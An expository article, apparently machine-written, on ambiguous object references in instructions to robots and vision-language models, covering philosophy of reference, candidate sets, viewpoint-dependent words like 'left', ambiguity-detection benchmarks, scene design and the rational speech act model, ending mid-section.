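# Ambiguous references in instructions, and how to judge whether an agent did what was meant

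## How an instruction can be carried out but not as it was meant

People usually describe the thing they want a robot, a software agent or another person to act on. If the description fits more than one thing, the listener may follow the instruction exactly and still act on the wrong one. For example, a table holds a plain red block, a plain blue block and a striped blue block. A speaker who wants the striped block beside the red one says "Put the blue block next to the red one", and the agent puts the plain blue block there.

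A blue block now stands next to the red one, as the instruction required, but the striped block the speaker meant has not moved. The agent has achieved literal success, meaning that the final state satisfies the words of the instruction under some accepted reading. It has not achieved intended success, which requires the final state the speaker meant, with the action done to the object the speaker meant. Whoever runs the test has to choose which standard to use when recording the result, because the positions of the blocks alone don't determine it.

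The example comes from a simulation in *Overcoming Referential Ambiguity in language-guided goal-conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Caselles-Dupré, Sigaud and Chetouani, 2022), in which an artificial teacher instructs an artificial learner to bring pairs of these blocks together. The teacher can mention only one attribute of each block, its colour or its texture. Eight sentences then correctly describe the goal of putting the red and striped blocks side by side, but six of them also describe some other pair. Only "red next to striped" and "striped next to red" describe the intended pair alone.

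"The blue block" and "the red one" are referring expressions, phrases that a speaker uses to pick out an object. In "the cup next to the plate", the plate is a landmark, a neighbouring object that the speaker uses to locate the cup. The candidate set contains every object in the scene that fits the referring expression under at least one accepted reading of its words. It has two members for "the blue block" and one for "the red one". The intended referent is the object the speaker had in mind, here the striped block.

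An instruction can be read in more than one way, so the set of candidate objects depends on which readings the tester accepts. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026), a benchmark of whether robotic agents hold back when they should, gives "Move the bottle next to the plate" as an example of an ambiguous instruction, in a scene with two similar bottles. "Next to the plate" could identify the bottle or say where to put it. A bottle at the far end of the table is a candidate only if the phrase gives the destination. If the tester accepts both readings, that bottle belongs in the set.

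### What the speaker refers to and what the words refer to

The philosopher Saul Kripke drew the underlying distinction in *Speaker's Reference and Semantic Reference* (1977). The semantic referent of an expression is the object that the conventions of the language assign to it. The speaker's referent is the object the speaker wishes to talk about and believes meets the conditions for being the semantic referent. In Kripke's example, two people see Smith in the distance and mistake him for Jones. One asks, "What is Jones doing?" and the other answers, "Raking the leaves." The name "Jones" still refers to Jones, but they are talking about Smith.

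"Intended referent" is a plainer name for the speaker's referent. The block case differs from the leaf-raking case: "Jones" has one bearer, who is the wrong man, whereas "the blue block" is true of both the striped block and another block. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Descriptions* (2004) sets out Bertrand Russell's 1905 analysis, on which "The F is G" combines three claims: there is an F, at most one thing is F, and something that is F is G. In symbols, this is ∃x(Fx ∧ ∀y(Fy → x = y) ∧ Gx). "The blue block" fails on the second claim because there are two blue blocks.

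Taken strictly, the same claim would rule out "The table is covered with books" in any world with two tables. One common reply is that context narrows what is under discussion, perhaps to the room. This works for most everyday descriptions, but not for "the blue block" when both blue blocks sit on the same tabletop. The course notes *Kripke on Donnellan* describe a similar failure, in which someone says "The table is covered with books" in a room with many tables, some covered and some bare, and nothing in the conversation indicates which one is meant. Even if the speaker has a particular table in mind, the hearer cannot understand the remark.

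An agent cannot inspect what a speaker has in mind, so it has to rely on the words, the scene and whatever the speaker did while talking. Smit, in *Speaker's Reference, Semantic Reference and Public Reference*, argues that Kripke's pair of notions is at best incomplete for this reason, and adds the public referent, the object that best fits the evidence available to everyone about what the speaker means. In Smit's example, someone says "the richest man in the world", wrongly believing that this is Warren Buffett. The listeners assume the speaker means Bill Gates, but the richest man is Carlos Slim. The speaker's referent is therefore Buffett, the semantic referent is Slim and the public referent is Gates. If the speaker in the block example was pointing at the striped block, that block was the public referent and the agent ignored evidence it could have used. If nothing favoured either blue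 block, there may have been no public referent, and the agent could only guess or ask.

### Why speakers leave the reference open

Speakers use ambiguous references constantly, and listeners usually understand them. In *The communicative function of ambiguity in language*, Piantadosi, Tily and Gibson (2011) argue that any efficient language will be ambiguous if context carries information about meaning. They are responding to Noam Chomsky, who had cited ambiguity as a sign that language is not well designed for communication.

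They measure a listener's uncertainty by Shannon entropy, H = −Σ P(m) log₂ P(m), the average number of bits needed to settle which meaning m the speaker intends. If the speaker is equally likely to want any of the three blocks, the uncertainty is log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits. The word "blue" leaves two equally likely blocks, so the uncertainty falls to 1 bit. If the speaker and listener have been moving striped things all morning, the context supplies that last bit, and another word supplying it would be redundant. An informative context always lowers the average uncertainty, so an efficient speaker only has to resolve what remains, and the words look ambiguous to anyone who doesn't know the context.

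In the same paper, Piantadosi and colleagues also argue that reusing easy words saves effort. When context keeps two meanings apart, a speaker can use the easier of two words for both. Easier words should therefore have more meanings. The researchers tested this prediction on word databases for English, German and Dutch, and found that shorter and more frequent word forms do have more meanings. This evidence is about words rather than descriptions of blocks, although the paper's information argument covers meanings of any kind. "Blue" is shorter to say than "striped", and surely more common. Pilots do the opposite of saving effort when they say "Bravo" instead of "B", because the longer word can be understood over a noisy radio.

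The argument assumes that the listener can easily work out the meaning from context, and that speaker and listener have similar expectations and a similar ability to use the context. Both assumptions usually hold for two people at a table, but may fail for a robot that receives one sentence and one camera image, with no record of the morning's work. A phrase that a colleague would have understood then leaves the robot with two candidates. Speakers also do not always use as few words as they could. *The role of pragmatic mechanisms in referential communication and categorization* notes that people often add a colour that the listener does not strictly need, and that the extra word can help the listener find the object in a crowded scene.

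### Other ways for an instruction to go wrong

A phrase that should pick out one object is referentially ambiguous when the words and the scene leave more than one candidate. Philosophers and linguists often use "ambiguity" more strictly, for an expression with several meanings, such as "bat". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ambiguity* (2011) gives "Jane's sister" as an example of the looser use, because people sometimes call it ambiguous when Jane has several sisters. "The blue block" is ambiguous in the same way, because every word in it is clear and the instruction would work if someone took the plain blue block away. Robotics researchers need the looser sense because they care about what an agent can do in a particular scene. *3D Instruction Ambiguity Detection* (2026) counts an instruction as referentially ambiguous when it does not let the agent isolate a single, well-defined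 set of target objects.

Vagueness is different from ambiguity. A vague word has borderline cases. With "Put the cup near the plate", it may be clear which cup and which plate are meant, but unclear whether thirty centimetres is near enough. A vague word can also make a reference ambiguous. "The block near the plate" may fit one block or two, depending on how close a block must be to count as near.

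An instruction can also leave out a requirement. A diner who orders filet mignon does not say "cooked", but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the diner will be annoyed if the waiter brings it raw, while a butcher's customer will not. The waiter has brought the right item but missed the unstated requirement that it be cooked. This is underspecification, in which an instruction leaves open something the task needs, whether that is the object, the action, the scope or a constraint. Referential ambiguity is the type of underspecification in which the object is left open. In "deal with the cup", an example from *3D Instruction Ambiguity Detection*, the object is clear but the action is not, since the agent could set the cup upright, move it or throw it away.

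Sometimes a description fits nothing. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* gives the example of "Pick up the red mug on the table" when the table has no red mug on it. Anything the agent picks up will be wrong, so the sensible response is to say that there is no such mug. Similarly, an agent can't open a window that is already open, even though the window exists.

Finally, an agent may fail even when the instruction is clear. *FIT-MAC* (2026), which describes a system for controlling robots, reports two such failures. In one run, the system was told to pick up the bowl next to the cookie box, but it chose the bowl next to the ramekin, and the robot grasped that one. In the other, it was told to pick up the bowl next to the ramekin and identified the right bowl, but the gripper repeatedly failed to grasp it. Rewording the instruction would not obviously have prevented either failure.

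An agent can look competent while making the wrong choice under a clear instruction. *InstructMove* (2026), a benchmark for robotic manipulation, examined 18 episodes in which the robot-control model π0.5 failed to reach the requested object. In most of them, the robot lifted a different object. Asked for a "yellow lemon", it went to a yellow lotion bottle. In 15 episodes, the object it lifted shared a conspicuous feature with the target, such as colour or shape. This only superficially resembles the block example, because the plain blue block is a blue block, while a lotion bottle is not a lemon under any accepted reading.

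### What a run can end in

For an instruction with more than one candidate, five outcomes are worth keeping apart.

| What the agent does | In the block example | Literal success | Intended success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acts on the intended referent | Puts the striped block beside the red one | Yes | Yes |
| Acts on another object that fits the words | Puts the plain blue block beside the red one | Yes | No |
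| Acts on an object that does not fit the words | Picks up the red block and moves it | No | No |
| Asks a question | "Which blue block?" | Not yet | Not yet |
| Takes no action | Leaves all three blocks where they are | No | No |

The entries for action assume that the agent completes the movement, but it can also choose the striped block and then drop it. A wrong-object action is an action on any object other than the intended referent. The term covers moving either the plain blue block or the red one, although of these two only the plain blue block fits the phrase.

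A plain success rate is the share of runs that pass. The tester scores each run against an answer key, which records the target or final state, so the key determines which outcomes are counted together. Suppose the key requires only a blue block next to the red one. The striped block and the plain blue block then both pass, and the tester cannot tell from the rate whether the speaker got the wrong one. If the key specifies the striped block, the plain blue block counts as a failure, but so do the red block, the unanswered question, the idle robot and the dropped striped block. A tester who sees a success rate of 60 per cent cannot tell whether the other 40 per cent were wrong guesses between two blue blocks or failures caused by a weak gripper.

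Several recent evaluations separate some of these cases. *ManipScope* (2026) records which object a robot selects as well as whether the episode succeeds, because a robot can fail by choosing the wrong object or after choosing the right one. *Spa-Bench* (2026) sorts failed runs into nine kinds, among them no action, a wrong object, a failed grasp, and an object of the right category but the wrong instance. The last label applies when the description excludes the chosen instance because of its state or its relation to its surroundings. It doesn't cover choosing the plain blue block in the block example, because the description there fits both blue blocks. *SG-CoT* (2026), a planning method for robots, scores separately whether the robot asks for clarification in an ambiguous situation and whether the final state matches the user's request.

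Even a result in the top row of the table may not mean that the agent understood the instruction. An agent that picks at random between the two blue blocks will move the striped one in about half its runs, and those runs will look the same as runs in which it understood. *InstructMove* makes a similar point about simple scenes, where a robot that responds to a single feature, such as colour, can succeed because the target is the only object with that feature.

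## Finding every object the instruction could pick out

A tester can't tell whether an agent misread an instruction without knowing which objects the words could refer to. The tester therefore has to check every object in the scene, including those the speaker never noticed.

The evaluator first splits the referring expression into a kind of object, its attributes and its relations to any landmarks. They then check every object in the scene and list those that match every part. If the relation words have more than one accepted reading, they repeat the test for each reading and combine the lists. "The blue block" has a kind and an attribute but no relation, so one pass finds both blue blocks.

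For a phrase with a landmark, write N for the kind of object, A for its attributes, L for the description of the landmark and Rᵣ for the relation under reading r. The candidates under that reading are

Cᵣ = { x : N(x) ∧ A(x) ∧ ∃y (L(y) ∧ Rᵣ(x, y)) }

and the candidate set is the union of Cᵣ over all accepted readings. Taking the union matters because every reading can leave exactly one object and the phrase can still be ambiguous, if different readings leave different objects.

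Software can do much of this. *Think, Act, Build* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that finds objects in rooms filmed with a depth camera. Given a request for a pillow, it separates the kind of object from the details that narrow the choice: the pillow is the top one, it lies nearer the table, and the scene includes a space between two beds. The system then outlines and numbers every pillow in one video frame, and a vision-language model, which takes both images and text, chooses a number. A tester could copy every step except the last, because a candidate set needs every pillow that fits the request, not just the best match.

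Each object should also appear in the list only once, which is hard to ensure when the scene comes from a moving camera. AmbiVer, the detection system in *3D Instruction Ambiguity Detection*, merges sightings of the same object from different angles. Without this step, its accuracy at telling ambiguous instructions from clear ones fell from 66.2 to 58.6 per cent, because several views of one object looked like several objects. AmbiVer also cannot recover an object that its detector missed. A tester using a simulator avoids both problems, since the simulator already holds a complete list of objects.

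### How close counts as "next to"

Suppose three cups stand 10, 25 and 60 cm from the only plate on a table, and someone asks for "the cup next to the plate". If "next to" means within 15 cm, the only candidate is the 10 cm cup, but a limit of 30 cm adds the 25 cm cup. A tester who accepts both limits has two candidates, because the 25 cm cup is within one of them. Someone might also take "next to" to mean "nearest", which leaves only the 10 cm cup.

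The tester has to record both the distance limit and the points it is measured between. If a plate is 26 cm across and a cup is 8 cm across, their centres are 17 cm apart even when they touch, so a 15 cm limit between centres would exclude every cup on the table. The distances in this example run from edge to edge.

If the test is not about the meaning of "next to", the simplest remedy is to remove the 25 cm cup. With cups only at 10 and 60 cm, any limit from 10 cm to just under 60 cm gives the same single candidate. A tester who wants to study borderline cases should leave the 25 cm cup in place and record the result under each limit.

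### When the landmark is not unique

A second plate at the far end of the table, with no cup near it, would make "the plate" ambiguous on its own. "The cup next to the plate" would still pick out a single cup, at least under the 15 cm limit, because only one cup is that close to any plate.

Nicholas Haddock raised this puzzle in 1987 with the phrase "the rabbit in the hat". If there are several rabbits and several hats, but only one rabbit is in a hat, people have no trouble finding that rabbit, even though "the hat" alone could refer to several hats. Russell's analysis, applied to "the hat" by itself, would require there to be only one hat. A program that settles the landmark (the hat) before looking for the target (the rabbit) has the same requirement, so it reports an ambiguity that a listener would not notice.

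The remedy is to search for pairs. List every cup and plate that stand in the required relation, then count the different cups in the list. The answer depends on where the second plate goes:

| Plates on the table | Candidates, 15 cm limit | Candidates, 30 cm limit |
|---|---|---|
| One | 10 cm cup | 10 cm and 25 cm cups |
| A second plate, far from every cup | 10 cm cup | 10 cm and 25 cm cups |
| A second plate, 12 cm beyond the 60 cm cup | 10 cm and 60 cm cups | All three cups |

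In the last row, the second plate makes the most distant cup a candidate. But a second plate doesn't always add a candidate. If a single cup stands between two plates, there are two cup-plate pairs but only one cup, so the agent knows what to pick up. The two plates would matter if the instruction were to put the cup next to the plate, because the plate would then be the destination.

### Whose left the speaker means

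Words such as "left" and "behind" depend on a viewpoint, and speakers often don't say whose. *AlloEgo-VLM* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "Find the plant right of the sofa", said to a robot that the sofa is facing. If there is a plant at each end of the sofa, the robot sees one to the right of the sofa, while a person sitting on the sofa would have the other on their right. Each reading picks out a different plant, so the candidate set contains both.

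*Do Vision-Language Models Represent Space and How?* (Lee, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three viewpoints that a speaker can leave unstated: the viewer's, the addressee's and the landmark's own. In its illustration, the same ball is behind a car as the camera sees it, to the left of the car for a woman standing in the scene, and to the right of it from the car's own viewpoint. A plate has no front, so the landmark's viewpoint doesn't apply in the cup example, but the people around the table can still disagree. *Visuospatial Perspective Taking in Multimodal Language Models* (Prunty, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a speaker who stands opposite the listener and asks for "the jar on the left", which is on the listener's right.

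A simulator can compute all of these readings. Let d be the arrow from the landmark to the object under test, and let ℓ be an arrow of length one pointing left from whichever viewpoint applies. On a generous reading, the object is left of the landmark whenever d · ℓ > 0, which covers the half-circle centred on "left". On a stricter reading, it must lie within 45 degrees of that direction, which means d · ℓ > |d| cos 45°. For someone standing directly opposite, ℓ changes sign, so left and right swap. Lee and colleagues used the half-circle in their scoring, but they note that the regions people accept vary by person and situation. A tester therefore has to choose an angle for "left", just as they have to choose a distance for "next to".

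Languages also differ in how they assign directions to a landmark with no front, such as a ball. English speakers usually treat the side nearer to them as the front and keep their own left and right. Hausa speakers tend to treat the far side as the front, so their "in front of the ball" can be an English speaker's "behind the ball". Tamil speakers tend to treat the ball as if it were a person facing them, so the near side is the front, but left and right are the reverse of the speaker's own.

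### What vision-language models do with "left"

Lee and colleagues tested how nine vision-language models handle these choices. They generated images in which one object moves around a landmark in 10-degree steps, with up to 36 images per scene, and asked yes-or-no questions of the form "Is the ball to the left of the car?" One part of the test used balls, which have no front. The other used a basketball, ten landmarks with a front, such as a car, a dog, a sofa and a laptop, and a person in the scene as the addressee. The questions either left the viewpoint open or specified the camera's, the addressee's or the landmark's. The English version had 720 test cases with balls and 57,600 with landmarks that have a front.

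When the question didn't specify a viewpoint, six of the nine models clearly favoured the camera's. The researchers measured this by comparing each model's tendency to answer "yes" with an ideal curve, (cos θ + 1)/2, where θ is the angle between the object's position and the direction asked about. For "left", the curve is 1 when the object is exactly to the left and 0 when it is exactly to the right. They averaged the error against this curve over left, right, front and behind, on a scale of 0 to 100. OpenAI's GPT-4o had an error of 35.1 for the camera's viewpoint, 50.9 for the landmark's and 51.3 for the addressee's.

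A preference for the camera's viewpoint matches English convention and is harmless in itself, but the models did badly when the question named a different viewpoint. With landmarks that have a front, GPT-4o was right 78.3 per cent of the time when told to use the camera's viewpoint, but every model fell to about 50 per cent, the level of guessing, when told to use the addressee's or the landmark's. GPT-4o also applied the English convention to questions in Tamil and Hausa, although those questions were machine translations and the results might have been different with natural ones.

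Newer models still show the gap. Xiao, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *LeRF*, report results for two models released in mid-2026, on questions that specify the viewpoint:

| Model | Camera's viewpoint | Another person's or object's | An imagined observer's |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 81.4% | 55.9% | 53.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, high effort | 84.3% | 48.1% | 45.8% |

Each of these questions had only one reading, so the failures show difficulty applying a reading rather than noticing that there are several. Xiao and colleagues trained a smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B, to draw arrows on the image showing which way is forward, left and up for the person or object in question. This raised its accuracy on questions from another's viewpoint from 47.1 to 54.0 per cent.

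The angle between the two viewpoints matters. Prunty and colleagues showed models a room from above, with a person in it and a letter or number on the floor, and asked whether the symbol was on the person's left or right. GPT-4o answered correctly 78 per cent of the time when the person's orientation was within 45 degrees of the viewer's, but 19 per cent when the two faced nearly opposite ways. A score so far below half suggests that the model was answering from its own viewpoint. OpenAI's reasoning models o3 and o4-mini did worst at intermediate angles. They may have learned to swap left and right for someone facing them but been unable to work out a quarter turn.

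Part of the difficulty may be reading the image. On text-only grid tasks in *Grid Spatial Understanding* (2026), Gemini 3 Pro completely solved several kinds of problem, including long routes in which an agent keeps turning, while GPT-4o tended to revert to a fixed compass frame. A model may find candidates it would miss in a photograph if a tester gives it the coordinates and directions as text, but computing the candidates directly is safer.

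The set of accepted readings can also determine which system looks better. Chen and colleagues put a simulated robot through ten searches in each of six arrangements. When the sofa faced the robot and the instruction stated no viewpoint, their scoring accepted only the plant on the sofa's own right. A robot using the standard Qwen 2.5-VL model failed all ten searches, while one using a version they had trained on viewpoints succeeded in all ten. The standard model had probably gone to the plant on the robot's right, since it succeeded in nine searches out of ten when the instruction added "from your perspective". English convention favours the robot's viewpoint here, and both plants belong in the candidate set. When a symmetrical table replaced the sofa and the scoring accepted either reading, both robots succeeded every time.

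If the landmark faces away from the robot, the robot's right and the landmark's right are the same, so this conflict does not arise. A speaker standing somewhere else may still have a different right. Lee and colleagues note that people instructing robots tend to take the robot's viewpoint, but this is only a tendency, so the speaker's viewpoint stays on the list.

### Whether models notice the ambiguity

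Ambi3D, the benchmark in *3D Instruction Ambiguity Detection*, tests whether a model can tell that an instruction is ambiguous in a given room. It has 22,081 instructions for 703 indoor scenes from ScanNet, a collection of 3D scans of real rooms. Of these, 10,480 are unambiguous and 11,601 ambiguous. The ambiguous ones fall into four types:

- Instance ambiguity (5,333 instructions): a bare class name such as "the cup", when the room has several cups.
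- Action ambiguity (2,302): a clear object but an unclear verb, such as "handle" or "adjust".
- Attribute ambiguity (2,216): a subjective or relative adjective, as in "the nice book" or "the large chair".
- Spatial ambiguity (1,750): a word such as "left" that depends on the observer.

"The blue block" is closest to the instance type, although it includes an adjective. The cup 25 cm away doesn't clearly fit any type, since "next to" depends on distance, not on an observer.

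The instructions came from three sources. A language model turned 8,224 existing questions about the rooms into commands, so that "What is the tallest object on the table?" became a request to pick that object up. Another 7,522 came from prompts designed to produce each type of ambiguity. People wrote the remaining 6,335 to look ambiguous without being so, for example by asking for "the chair by the window" in a room with many chairs. Three of the twelve trained annotators then judged each instruction independently while viewing the scan. The researchers kept an instruction only if all three agreed on whether it was ambiguous, and settled the type of ambiguity by majority vote.

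The table gives the percentage of correct judgements, without any training on Ambi3D, for AmbiVer and six of the ten other systems.

| System | Instance | Attribute | Spatial | Action | Unambiguous | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AmbiVer | 53.6 | 87.6 | 78.1 | 58.6 | 67.7 | 66.2 |
| LLaVA-3D | 59.6 | 95.6 | 62.9 | 91.0 | 54.3 | 64.2 |
| LLaVA-Video | 90.4 | 97.2 | 88.1 | 92.0 | 20.5 | 57.9 |
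| Qwen3-VL | 27.5 | 66.7 | 48.7 | 23.3 | 78.2 | 56.8 |
| InternVL-3.5 | 21.0 | 39.3 | 10.9 | 11.6 | 94.4 | 55.9 |
| Robin3D | 7.0 | 9.7 | 5.3 | 7.8 | 94.0 | 48.5 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Video | 3.1 | 5.9 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 98.4 | 48.1 |

The other four systems scored between 47.7 and 50.1 per cent overall. Answering "ambiguous" every time would have scored 52.5.

The scores by type are easy to misread. LLaVA-Video scores very well on all four kinds of ambiguity, but it also labels about four in five clear instructions ambiguous. LLaVA-NeXT-Video labels nearly everything clear. Neither shows much sign of checking the room. AmbiVer is more informative because it gives a Qwen3-VL model a map of the room and pictures of up to six candidates before the model makes the final judgement. Qwen3-VL on its own scored about nine points lower, so listing the candidates first does seem to help. Even so, AmbiVer detected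 only 53.6 per cent of the instance cases, which mostly require counting.

After training on Ambi3D's own examples, the ten other systems scored between 76.9 and 82.8 per cent on the test portion, compared with 84.8 for AmbiVer. Some of the gain from training may come from the wording of the instructions. A verb like "handle" strongly suggests that an instruction is ambiguous, whatever is in the room. Training a model on the text alone would show how well it can do from wording. The video models tested also have only seven or eight billion parameters, so these figures are weak evidence about the largest models of late 2026.

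### What the discarded instructions would have added

Requiring three annotators to agree gives clean labels, but it removes the instructions that people find hard to classify. With the three cups, an annotator who takes "next to" to mean within touching distance would call the instruction clear, and one who reads the phrase more loosely would call it ambiguous, so the agreement requirement would probably exclude it.

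Suppose each of three annotators independently has probability p of calling an instruction ambiguous. All three agree with probability p³ + (1 − p)³. For an instruction that nearly everyone finds ambiguous, with p = 0.95, this is 86 per cent. It falls to 37 per cent at p = 0.7 and 25 per cent at p = 0.5. Accuracy on the instructions on which all three agree will therefore tend to overstate how well a model would do on the full set.

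Some contested instructions still get through, but without any record of the disagreement. If 70 per cent of people would call each instruction ambiguous (p = 0.7), about 93 per cent of those that get through are labelled "ambiguous". It would be better to keep the split votes and report accuracy on them separately. A model's uncertainty is not obviously a mistake where people disagree, and an evaluation that discards those cases cannot detect that uncertainty.

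### Building a scene with exactly one target

To make an instruction clear, a tester has to ensure that only one object fits it. It is just as important that other objects nearly fit, because otherwise the agent may succeed without using the whole phrase. In *ReaSCAN*, Wu, Ong and colleagues (2021) found this problem in gSCAN, an earlier test in which an agent follows written commands in a grid of coloured shapes. One part of gSCAN was meant to test whether an agent could combine "yellow" and "square" after learning the words separately. The agent needed both colour and shape to identify the target in only 62.7 per cent of the examples. Colour alone was enough in 25.2 per cent, shape alone in 10.6 per cent, and either one in 1.4 per cent. An agent that ignored "square" would still have had only one possible target in more than a quarter of the examples.

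gSCAN had chosen most of its other objects at random. ReaSCAN, the replacement that Wu and colleagues built, adds objects that catch particular mistakes. Its commands can include relations, such as "in the same row as a blue square". A relation-based distractor is an object that satisfies only part of the relational description, so an agent that ignores the rest has more than one object to choose from. Other distractors differ from the target in one attribute, or become the target if the agent mixes up which adjective goes with which noun. On the table, the 60 cm cup makes "next to the plate" necessary, and a spoon beside the plate makes "cup" necessary.

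These additions greatly reduced the accuracy of one of the two models that Wu and colleagues trained. On commands with two relational clauses, the weaker model produced the correct sequence of actions in 89.8 per cent of cases when the distractors were random, but in 52.8 per cent when they were designed. The stronger model, which represents the objects and their relations as a network, dropped only from 98.0 to 96.9 per cent. The gap between the models was therefore 8.2 percentage points with random distractors and 44.1 with designed ones.

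Every near miss raises the risk that a second object will fit the description by accident. ReaSCAN checks for this by subgraph matching. It represents the scene as a graph, with a node for each object and edges for relations such as "same row" or "same colour", and turns the command into a smaller graph of the same kind. It then looks for every place where the small graph fits inside the large one. If more than one object can fill the target's position, the program discards the scene and generates another. This extends the search for pairs in the cup example to longer descriptions. Subgraph matching is hard for computers in general, but Wu and colleagues give a method whose running time grows roughly as nᵏ for n objects and k clauses, which is manageable with at most 16 objects and two clauses.

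ReaSCAN guarantees a single target only for the relations it uses, which are exact on a grid, where two shapes are either in the same row or not. It also allows only two sizes in any scene where the command mentions size, so "small" has no borderline cases. On a real table, whether a relation holds can depend on the distance limit and the viewpoint, so the tester would have to run the match once for each limit and each viewpoint, and keep the scene only if every run returns the same object.

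ReaSCAN also avoids Haddock's puzzle. Its commands use "the" before a description only when one object in the scene fits it, and "a" otherwise, so the only rabbit in a hat would be called "a rabbit that is inside of a hat" if the scene had other rabbits and hats. This rule keeps the commands precise, but an agent trained on them gets no practice with the way people use "the".

### Asking a second person to find the object

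Photographs don't come with a list of objects and relations, so a program cannot run the same check on them. *Generation and Comprehension of Unambiguous Object Descriptions* (Mao, Huang and colleagues, 2015) introduced Google's RefExp dataset, which relied on a second person to check each description. The researchers picked objects from photographs containing two to four of the same type, each filling at least 5 per cent of the image. One worker saw an object highlighted and wrote a description that should fit only that one. Another worker saw the photograph and the description without the highlighting, and had to click on the object. The researchers kept the description if the click landed inside the object's outline. Otherwise they discarded it and had someone write another, for up to three rounds. They ended up with 104,560 descriptions.

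Ambi3D's annotators recorded whether an instruction was ambiguous, but not which object they had in mind. Three people could therefore all call "the plant right of the sofa" clear while thinking of different plants. Asking each of them to click on the plant they meant would reveal the disagreement.

One click is still weak evidence that no other object fits. A worker who reads "the blue block" and guesses will click the striped block half the time. Suppose 20 per cent of the descriptions fit two objects equally well and every clear description passes. After one click, about 11 per cent of the descriptions that pass will be ambiguous. If three people must each click the right object, the figure falls to about 3 per cent, provided they guess independently. They may not, because a large or central object attracts everyone's attention, and then an ambiguous description can pass every time. A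 button for "more than one object fits" would let a careful worker report the problem instead of guessing.

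## Establishing which object was meant

When there are two blue blocks, the phrase "the blue block" doesn't show which one the speaker meant. The safest way to know is to record the target before anyone writes the instruction.

In *Grounding Language in Multi-Perspective Referential Communication*, Tang, Mao and Suhr (2024) placed three balls in a 3D room with a speaker and a listener, who saw the room from different positions. The listener saw three red balls, but the speaker saw one of them in blue and had to describe where it was. The listener then clicked on a ball. The software had picked the target before the speaker wrote anything, so the researchers knew which ball the speaker meant even when the description was poor.

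A tester can do the same with the blocks by outlining the striped one on the speaker's screen, saving its identifier and then asking for an instruction. If speakers should choose the block themselves, they can click on it before typing. Saving what the speaker could see and had just been doing also helps, because a listener may need that information to work out the target.

An advance record also exposes slips of the tongue. If someone means the striped block but says "the red block", the instruction looks clear, and only the record shows that it names the wrong object.

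### Guessing the target afterwards

Without such a record, an instruction may not show which object was meant. For *Naming Objects for Vision-and-Language Manipulation*, Nishikawa, Aoyama and colleagues (2023) asked 15 volunteers to write one pick-and-place instruction for each of 20 simulated tabletop scenes, and told them that the robot should be able to identify the target uniquely. An experienced annotator still judged 51 of the 300 instructions (17 per cent) to be ambiguous. The paper uses "ambiguous" more broadly than usual, to cover 31 descriptions that fitted several objects and 24 that were wrong, such as a request for a cat in a scene with only a dog. Four instructions must have had both problems.

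Each volunteer had one object in mind, but for the ambiguous instructions the annotator had to guess which. Those guesses became the answer key.

To test whether naming objects helps, the researchers included a condition in which the user showed the robot an object, told it the object's name, and then used that name in the instruction. With naming, the robot succeeded on 32 of the 51 ambiguous instructions (62.7 per cent), up from 16 (31.4 per cent). The names replaced the volunteers' descriptions of whichever objects the annotator had selected, so the named instructions always matched the answer key. Without naming, a robot that found the object the volunteer meant would still fail if the annotator had guessed a different one. Naming very probably helps, but this comparison may exaggerate how much.

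Suppose the annotator guesses correctly 70 per cent of the time. An agent that always finds the intended object will score 70 per cent, while one that always makes the same guess as the annotator will score 100. Even a careful annotator can have good reasons for guessing wrong, as in the blocks example.

### Working back from the word to the object

In *Predicting Pragmatic Reasoning in Language Games*, Frank and Goodman (2012) proposed what is now called the rational speech act (RSA) model of how a listener infers what a speaker means. *Practical introduction to RSA* (2021) describes the basic version as three layers of reasoning: a literal listener, a speaker who reasons about that listener, and a second listener who reasons about that speaker. To apply the model to the blocks, we assume that the speaker must use one of four words (red, blue, plain or striped) and is equally likely to want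 any of the three blocks.

The literal listener uses only the meanings of the words. "Red" and "striped" each fit one block, so either word identifies a single block. "Blue" and "plain" each fit two, so after either word the literal listener assigns each matching block a probability of 1/2.

The speaker chooses among the true words in proportion to how likely each is to lead the literal listener to the target. For the striped block, "striped" would work with probability 1 and "blue" with probability 1/2, so the speaker says "striped" two-thirds of the time and "blue" one-third. For the plain blue block, "blue" and "plain" are equally likely to work, so the speaker uses each half the time.

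| Block the speaker means | "red" | "blue" | "plain" | "striped" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red plain | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Blue plain | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Blue striped | 0 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 |

The second listener hears "blue" and compares the entries in that column, which are 1/2 for the plain blue block and 1/3 for the striped block. These become 0.6 and 0.4 when scaled to add up to 1. The listener leans towards the plain blue block because someone who meant the striped one would more often have said "striped".

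In symbols, the probability that the speaker meant object r, given the word w, is

P(r | w) = P(w | r) P(r) / Σ P(w | r′) P(r′)

where the sum runs over all the objects, P(r) is the probability of r before anyone speaks, and P(w | r) is proportional to 1/|w| for each word that fits r. Here |w| is the number of objects that the word fits.

In the running example, the speaker meant the striped block, so the listener's best guess is wrong. If speakers behave as the model assumes, that guess will be wrong 40 per cent of the time they say "blue". Good reasoning may or may not excuse the mistake, but a tester can't use the best guess in place of a record of which object the speaker meant.

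The result depends heavily on the starting probabilities. If the speaker has been moving striped things all morning, the striped block might start out three times as likely as the plain blue one. Its probability after the speaker says "blue" would then be about 0.67. The striped block is the better guess whenever it starts out more than one and a half times as likely as the plain blue one.

It also depends on how carefully the speaker chooses words. In the *Supplementary Materials* (2012) to their paper, Frank and Goodman derive the word-choice rule from a more general one with a setting, α, for how consistently the speaker picks the most useful word. They set α to 1. For the three blocks with equal starting probabilities, the general rule gives

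P(plain blue | "blue") = (1 + 2^α) / (3 + 2^α)

At α = 0, the speaker picks any true word at random, so the listener gives the two blocks equal probability. The probability the listener gives the favoured block rises to 0.6 at α = 1, 0.71 at α = 2 and 0.89 at α = 4. So the more careful the listener thinks the speaker is, the more confidently the listener picks the wrong block when the speaker was actually careless.

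### Whether people reason this way

Frank and Goodman tested the model on 745 people in the United States, recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Each saw three objects that varied in two of three features: colour, shape and texture. The researchers used seven kinds of arrangement, including one with the same structure as the three blocks. Participants divided 100 points among the possible answers, as if placing bets.

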